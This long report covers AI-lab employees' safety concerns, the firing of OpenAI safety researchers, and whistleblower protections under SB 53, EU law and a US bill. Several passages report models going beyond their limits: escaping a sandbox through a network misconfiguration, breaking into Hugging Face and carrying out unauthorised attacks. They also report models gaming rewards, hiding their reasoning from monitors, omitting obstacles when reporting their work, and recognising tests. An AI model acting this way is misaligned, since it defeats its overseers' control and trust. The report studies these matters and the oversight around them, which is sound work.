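One worry was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach a capable model to cheat for the reward, possibly by bypassing safety restrictions. The other was that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some sources described tests in which the systems were difficult, or at times impossible, to control. One researcher said that if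 models keep getting smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some of the sources thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several feared executives would put profit before safety and had become "out of touch" with how serious the risks were.

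OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic came closest to answering the charge about profit, saying it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

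Many of the publicly known incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved internal models that the company never meant to release. Companies also use such models heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release but its employees used for coding, agent work and generating data. An engineer who gets a release halted may therefore protect the public from misuse of a model while her colleagues keep giving it access to the company's code.

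A model can also be halted during training, and ordering an hour's pause is much easier than cancelling a launch. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. GPT-6.1 wasn't one of them. A monitoring system had raised the alarm within 15 minutes, so no employee had to be the first to object. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It has also recommended monitors that automatically pause a training run and alert whoever is on call, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

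The Axios report can't show how common these fears are. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 who listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. The report may still have corrected some pluralistic ignorance, since an engineer who had assumed from her colleagues' calm that they weren't worried could read that others were alarmed. But the sources were anonymous, so she couldn't tell whether any of them worked near her or would support her in a meeting.

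### What changes when the rule comes first

Without a rule about stolen passwords, Ruth has to tell forty people that she thinks their launch should wait. If the team had agreed in the spring to allow at most two bad runs in 200, her colleagues would have less reason to feel judged by her, because they would have accepted the limit before anyone knew whose work it would delay. That might spare her some of the dislike that people who refused faced in Monin's experiments.

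The rule also makes Ruth less dependent on what others do. Reporting a number that the rule requires isn't a refusal, so even an engineer with a high threshold may do it alone.

The wording of a team's rule can also change what silence means. Under "Postpone the launch if there are more than two bad runs," the team can launch even if nobody reruns the test, whereas "Launch only after the final version has had at most two bad runs" requires them to wait until somebody does. Under the second wording, Ruth's committee couldn't have relied on a three-week-old report, and nobody could have mistaken her colleagues' silence for consent, a mistake Thiokol's and NASA's managers made before the Challenger launch.

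OpenAI moved towards the second kind of rule in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that staff could not continue their training runs until they met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. In its November post, it lists safety cases among the processes it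 has introduced, along with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

The social benefits are an inference from the experiments and from Challenger, because nobody seems to have compared AI teams with and without such rules. A list of tests may also make it harder for an engineer to get colleagues to listen to a worry that isn't on it. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off were in that position.

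### Rewriting the rule, or deciding that the model has passed

AI companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both conditions for halting development and provisions for updating the policies among their shared elements. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and loosened its commitment to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and keep the risk of severe harm from rising meaningfully.

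Some revisions are improvements. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026 when it slowed Astra down under the existing one. Much of the existing framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, and the new safeguards were stricter. But an engineer can't rely on a rule in a dispute if the executives she is arguing with could replace it before the next launch.

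Leaving the rule alone and judging that the model has met it can be easier still. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the model was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. The decline in GPT-6.2 may have been much smaller, and OpenAI disclosed it. But without GPT-6.1's scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the company held both models to the same standard.

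Comparing each model with the last one also lets standards slip gradually, much as each damaged O-ring made the next seem normal. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Thezvi argues that even unchanged scores are bad news, because newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes the results more misleading.

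Repeated testing can also get a model past a numerical limit. Suppose a model misuses passwords in 2% of runs, twice the rate that Ruth's team allows. It would pass a single test of 200 runs about 24% of the time. If the team may make a trivial fix and retest, the model has about a 55% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if nobody lies. The rule therefore needs to specify how many attempts count, and someone with no stake in the launch date should probably keep the record.

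Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make that decision. He wants governments to assess models before release. OpenAI's proposal is more modest. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested common standards under which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One company would find it harder to rewrite a shared rule when a rival got ahead.

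They left open who would enforce it. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published results for its own models. But its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare across companies, and outsiders can't check them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

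## Dismissals at OpenAI and what happens to those who speak

Three days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Both sides have since given public accounts, but outsiders still don't know exactly what OpenAI thinks the three did.

### The search for a leak

All three worked on ways to keep AI models under human oversight. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, on why companies should preserve this ability. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why the newest models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. According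 to Korbak and colleagues, she also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularized.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak the technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to help read the logs. Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt about a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised these conversations and that he removed company secrets from the draft he shared.

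On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

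### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its secrets. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

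Korbak suspects that OpenAI instead fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked for three things rather than their jobs back: that OpenAI give outside auditors the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, avoid making models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

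OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and generally kept employment matters private. It agreed with the letter that the industry should keep its models monitorable. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. It later said that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox wasn't in itself a problem.

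Each account leaves something unexplained. If Wang's access was not the problem, either OpenAI objected to something else she did or the reason she says it gave her was not the real one. But if OpenAI fires people for worrying about unreadable reasoning, it is odd that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly raised the same worry in September, though he may have more freedom to do so than a researcher.

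Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. The letter also cites a New York Times report that two other employees warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is right, the two employees flagged a real danger early to people who could have acted on it, but those people put the launch schedule first.

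### An earlier dismissal, and a tool for finding leakers

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. She had told colleagues she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Futurism reported that she called the allegation "absolutely false".

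Her alleged offence is at least separate from her dissent. Someone with access to the personnel file could investigate whether the discrimination happened without having an opinion about adult content. With Korbak and Balesni, the same conversations may have been both their safety work and their alleged offence.

In 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

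By early 2026 OpenAI reportedly had a new way to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises an article in The Information that relied on one unnamed source. When a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff paste it into a version of ChatGPT that can read employees' email, Slack messages and internal documents. The tool finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way or used the tool in September.

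Having access to a document is very weak evidence of leaking it. If 200 people could open a file and one of them leaked it, each has on average a 0.5% chance of being the leaker. Investigators need something else to narrow the group, and an obvious choice is contact with outsiders, which safety researchers who work with auditors have a lot of. So even investigators with no hostility towards safety work would probably look at people like Korbak and Balesni early.

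### Why outsiders can rarely tell retaliation from discipline

An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated without knowing how it treats employees who break the same rules but never criticise it. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The rule would look like a pretext if hundreds of OpenAI employees use them with outside contacts and only three lost their jobs, but not if OpenAI dismisses everyone it catches. Only the company could make that comparison. The deleted messages might also have shown whether the researchers did anything wrong.

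Motives can also be mixed. A manager may look closely at an employee because she is a nuisance, and then find that she has broken a rule. Or the company may have made a mistake. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Even good statistics wouldn't show why a particular person was dismissed. Suppose a company dismisses 1% of its staff each year for breaking rules, but 2% of those who criticise it, although critics break the rules no more often than anyone else. The company is clearly retaliating. But half the critics it dismisses would have lost their jobs anyway, and nobody could tell from these figures which ones.

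### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

Suppose Ruth works at OpenAI and wants to show her seven bad runs to someone at METR. She might believe the three researchers and conclude that talking to auditors can end her career, or believe OpenAI and conclude that three experienced colleagues mishandled information, though the company won't say what counts as mishandling it. Either way, her safest response is to avoid everything the three were doing, including what may have been acceptable.

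A severe punishment for an unclear offence is therefore enough to create a chilling effect, even without retaliation. If OpenAI had fired someone for a clear offence, such as selling documents to a competitor, few engineers would have become more nervous about flagging a bad test result.

A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but it can still publish the rule. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's. It told its employees to share information with them, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Under a rule like that, Ruth could show METR her logs without guessing whether she was allowed to.

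### A claim that nobody has measured

The main evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI is what the three researchers say their former colleagues have told them. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is in a dispute with the company, and people who contact a dismissed friend may be more worried than the rest. OpenAI replied that staff debate safety every day, often very critically, but that doesn't show how afraid they are either.

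Some people kept talking, including the anonymous sources for Axios's November report on unreleased models. But nobody knows how many more would have spoken, or given their names, if OpenAI had not dismissed the three. Dismissals can also bring people into a dispute, as when Google's led Sofia Liguori to learn about Project Nimbus.

A proper measurement would compare how often staff raised similar problems before and after the dismissals, ideally alongside the same comparison at a company that had dismissed nobody. AIWI's current survey may show how common fear is among AI company staff. But AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so its report probably won't show whether people at OpenAI are more afraid than people elsewhere.

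Employees' fear of speaking would matter a good deal for OpenAI's new outside assessors, who depend partly on what employees tell them. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's Slack. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

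In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the three former employees see these terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and thinks the dismissals may make staff even more cautious. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But Ruth couldn't approach Apollo in confidence unless she was already on the list. If the assessors hear little from staff, it will be hard to know whether fear or the rules kept people away.

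### Six people who gave their names

In April 2026 AIWI published a collection of cases to show AI company staff what had happened to others who spoke up. AIWI found more than 70 cases and selected 22, six involving named people and sixteen involving anonymous sources. The table shows where AIWI says each named person reported first, and which later changes AIWI connects with the case.

| Person and company | Concern | First report | Later change |
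|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | Censored search engine for China | Inside | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | Inside | Google reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system | Inside | Recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual pictures from an image generator | Inside | Microsoft updated safety features |
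| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from social media algorithms | Outside | British and EU laws on online platforms |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Secrecy about AI risks | Outside | A Californian AI law |

AIWI says in its announcement that the people in the named cases tried internal channels first, but on its website it says this only of a majority. The difference may partly come from what counts as an internal channel. Kokotajlo had urged Altman in person to change course, which many people would consider trying one.

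Three of the six went on to found organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski had the worst outcome of those AIWI describes. He faced surveillance and sanctions after raising concerns, and although he won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, he remains unemployed. These cases are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's prospects, because the collection includes only cases that became public. Fame probably also helped the founders find supporters.

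AIWI says all six cases had an impact on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as impact, and a case that drew no scrutiny is unlikely to have become well known. Its larger claims are harder to support. Both laws it links to Haugen were already in draft when she went public in autumn 2021, so her testimony can't have started them, though it may have changed them. Google's own privacy reviewers seem to have done more than Poulson to end the Chinese search engine. AIWI concedes that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later policy is unknown.

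The organisation campaigns for whistleblower protection. It asked the whistleblowers to review their own cases but didn't contact the companies. That is understandable for a resource meant to support insiders, but the companies' accounts might have changed some of the stories.

### Is disclosure becoming anonymous?

AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases all date from March 2025 to February 2026, while its six named cases span nearly a decade. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far more common than named disclosure. This may be true, but the comparison is weak because AIWI collected the anonymous cases from a single year of news reports and has no equivalent count for earlier years, when journalists also relied on unnamed sources.

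The anonymous cases are also mixed, and only some involve an employee of an AI company who reported a danger and hid their identity. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* includes a story from a former government official about a Pentagon contract, and one about federal workers who feared that the government was using xAI's model Grok to monitor them. Another covers legal demands OpenAI sent to its critics, who gave their names. Others concern delays in building data centres or the departure of xAI's founders.

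In August 2025, a Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Readers didn't need to know or trust the employee because they had the document. An anonymous description of a danger is easier to dismiss, but an engineer who hands over a document also provides the text that a leak-tracing tool like OpenAI's needs to look for the source.

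## Legal protection and reporting channels for AI staff

Anonymity protects an engineer who reports a danger only until the company identifies her. After that, she has to rely on whistleblower laws, which mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve breaking the law.

Suppose Ruth believes her model may be able to escape its test environment, but her company has broken no law and the model has hurt nobody. Whether she could safely tell anyone depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells. California and the European Union have laws that might protect her, and the US Congress is considering another.

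### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its new whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that injures someone after its developer loses control of it. Ruth probably qualifies because she tests whether models stay within their permissions, but a colleague who writes training software might not, even if they notice a model exceeding its permissions.

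Ruth would need reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

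A model that escapes its test environment is evading its developer's control, and Ruth wouldn't have to wait for it to hurt someone before reporting it. But she would have to connect the escape to a disaster of that size. As far as anyone knows, the break-in at Hugging Face did far less than a billion dollars of damage. If Ruth expected only similar damage, SB 53 might not protect her.

A covered employee could report the problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

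SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's transparency rules. These rules require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Ruth's company had published a rule against launching any model with more than two bad runs in 200, launching her model with seven would be illegal, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Colleagues outside the safety team could also report the launch, because an older California law protects staff in any job who report lawbreaking. The company could still weaken its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

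These larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses them personally. Every company under the law must tell covered employees about their rights, for instance in writing once a year. That might help with the problem Koch described, that many AI staff didn't know their company had a whistleblowing policy.

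### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the extended protection applies from 2 August 2026.

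The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation they deal with through work, so it should cover an outside evaluator who finds one at an AI company.

Ruth would need reasonable grounds to believe that a breach was very likely, even if she had no proof and it hadn't happened yet. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the duties of companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers. Ruth suspects a breach of those duties if she thinks her company has done too little to contain the model, but the directive doesn't protect her if she thinks the company has done everything the Act requires and the model could still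 escape.

In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch say it is also unclear whether the protection covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

Ruth could use her company's reporting channel or go straight to a national authority. If she went public, the directive would protect her only in some circumstances, such as when she had already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. It would also protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent or that an authority would probably not deal with it. Each country has written the directive into its own law, and Koivula and Koch warn that several have done so imperfectly.

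Since November 2025, AI staff have also been able to report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and documents in any EU language, and the office can ask further questions through a secure inbox. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People with no professional connection to the company must use the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

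AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all reports and can't share anything that could identify a sender without that person's consent. AIWI thinks well of the channel but also advised on the policies behind it. An engineer in California may use the channel, but EU law won't protect her if her employer finds out.

The office also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, so Ruth could report an escape risk that breaks no rule. But she would rely on the office to keep her identity secret, and would have no legal protection if it failed to do so.

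### The federal bill

The US Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for particular industries, such as nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has not yet passed one for AI. Staff at publicly traded companies may be protected if they report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but an unsafe model is not in itself securities fraud.

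The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. It would protect them when they report any "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this the most important part of the bill because a whistleblower wouldn't have to point to a broken law.

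Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this standard has protected federal employees who report such dangers for decades. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government, and say it is unclear whether current law would have given that person any protection.

The bill's wording might still be a problem for Ruth. It lets people report a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, and a company can't fail to respond to a danger it hasn't heard about. Read literally, the bill might not cover Ruth's first warning, only a later one made after her managers had dismissed the first. A court might read it more broadly. Another part of the bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Ruth could also try to rely on that part if the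 flaw that lets the model escape could be used to steal it.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about responding. They argue that this wording would require whistleblowers to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They work for AIWI and another group that supports the bill, so their criticism is not an attempt to stop it.

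Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to a federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first. But double pay may not make up for lost shares, and winning in court years later is little use to someone who has had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to forbid retaliation through a person's visa status.

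Congress hasn't passed any of this. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 in the Senate by unanimous consent. Any one senator can block such a request, as a Democrat did with a different bill (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

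*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill at the start of December, so the whistleblower amendment could still become law with the bill. S. 1792 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and someone would have to reintroduce it. It has a reasonable chance of finding a sponsor, since three of the six senators who introduced it are Democrats, whose party will control both chambers.

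The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a rival proposal, might weaken protection in California. It contains its own whistleblower protections, but it would also override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived would depend on whether courts saw them as regulating AI development or employment.

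### Whom Ruth could tell

The table assumes that Ruth works in safety testing and, for the EU column, that EU law governs her contract.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | S. 1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must reasonably believe | The danger comes from a catastrophic risk | A breach of EU law has happened or is very likely | The company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
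| Inside the company | A superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The company's reporting channel | A superior, or anyone with authority to act |
| In government | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | A national authority or the AI Office | A regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No | No | No |
| A journalist or the public | No | In some circumstances | No |

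The engineer would be best protected if she expected a catastrophe or suspected that the company had broken the law. In the hypothetical, she fears an escape of uncertain size from a company that obeys the law, and neither of the laws in force covers that case very well. The bill S. 1792 would cover it better, at least after a manager has ignored her.

None of the three would let Ruth stop the launch. Their deadlines run to weeks or months, and she had two days when she found the password problem.

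### Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal

A court, like other outsiders, may struggle to tell retaliation from discipline, so it matters a great deal which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

If a company dismisses critics at twice the usual rate, even though they break no more rules than other staff, there is an even chance that a dismissed critic lost her job because she spoke up. If she had to prove this, she would lose, because she would need better than even odds. Under SB 53, she only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and even odds don't meet that standard either. Some people who broke the rules would win cases this way, but the company has the personnel files, so it is better able to show how it treats other rule-breakers.

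S. 1792 would work in much the same way. The EU directive is more generous to employees. A court must presume retaliation once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm. Gitau and colleagues want a similar presumption in the United States for anything an employer does to a whistleblower within 90 days.

SB 53 also lets a judge issue a temporary order before the case is over, presumably including one to give the employee her job back. In deciding whether to issue an order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

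These rules help only if the law protects the report. SB 53 might cover Korbak's warnings to OpenAI about monitoring if he made them to someone with authority over him and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. It would not cover his conversations with METR. OpenAI could therefore win by proving that it would have dismissed him for those conversations alone, even if his warnings also contributed to the decision.

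### What companies promise on their own

OpenAI's policy of January 2026 covers a wider range of concerns than SB 53. Ruth could use OpenAI's anonymous hotline to report a possible escape even if she expected no catastrophe and no breach of any rule. Anthropic's anonymous channel takes only reports of possible breaches of the company's own policy, though the board gets regular updates on them. Google DeepMind had not published such a policy by January 2026.

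SB 53 sets minimum requirements for how large developers handle reports from covered employees, regardless of company policy. The company must update the employee monthly and share the report with its directors. These requirements apply only to concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law's transparency rules. For other concerns, employees depend on the company to follow its own policy.

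Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, outside the EU, and SB 53 probably does not cover them. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 may protect them better than SB 53 or EU law, because it covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Dissent channels in government

Protecting an engineer's job doesn't require anyone to check whether her safety concern is right. Several US government agencies have formal channels for staff who disagree with a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes these channels as a model for AI in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it.

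Making leaders aware of objections may achieve little. The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, mainly for disagreements over foreign policy. In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent memo against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should accept the policy or leave.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, tries to resolve employees' technical disagreements through its Differing Professional Opinions Process. Three people review the case, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue for them, and can appeal if they aren't satisfied with the panel's answer.

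At Ruth's company, three engineers with no stake in the launch would read her logs, so she wouldn't have to persuade the forty people who want to launch. The surrogate might not keep her anonymous for long, though, since only she reran the test. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using government dissent channels, and that some who used them were retaliated against. It is also uncertain whether American whistleblower law protects them.

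A panel would work best if someone could hold the launch while it met. For a future government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a form of stop-work authority in which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by telling one designated person. The employee would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. She concedes that someone could use this authority for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a halt and a safety team decides quickly.

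### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

AI companies have objected that whistleblower laws could expose their trade secrets. This objection is stronger against public disclosure, which SB 53 and S. 1792 don't protect, than against reports to officials. California keeps employees' reports out of public records, and its Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. EU law goes further in the whistleblower's favour by allowing her to reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose a breach. The authority that receives the secret may use it only to follow up her report.

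Security risks make it hard to report some safety concerns to the government. A detailed report on how a model might escape could help someone attack the company, and a government office may be easier to hack than a frontier AI company. An official could reduce this risk by inspecting the evidence at the company, but the whistleblower would have to trust the company not to tamper with it before the inspection.

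These laws protect staff least in classified work. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who, like Kirsch, worries about unreliable models in classified military work might therefore get little help from either law.

People can also report dangers that turn out not to exist. All three laws protect people who make a mistaken report if they had reasonable grounds for it. This protection is necessary because Ruth can't be sure that her model will escape until it does. The EU also requires its members to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and members may let authorities close minor or repetitive cases. Honest mistakes can still reach a regulator, where they take up far more of everyone's time than if a colleague had cleared them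 up in an afternoon. This is a reason to have an internal channel that staff trust enough to try first.

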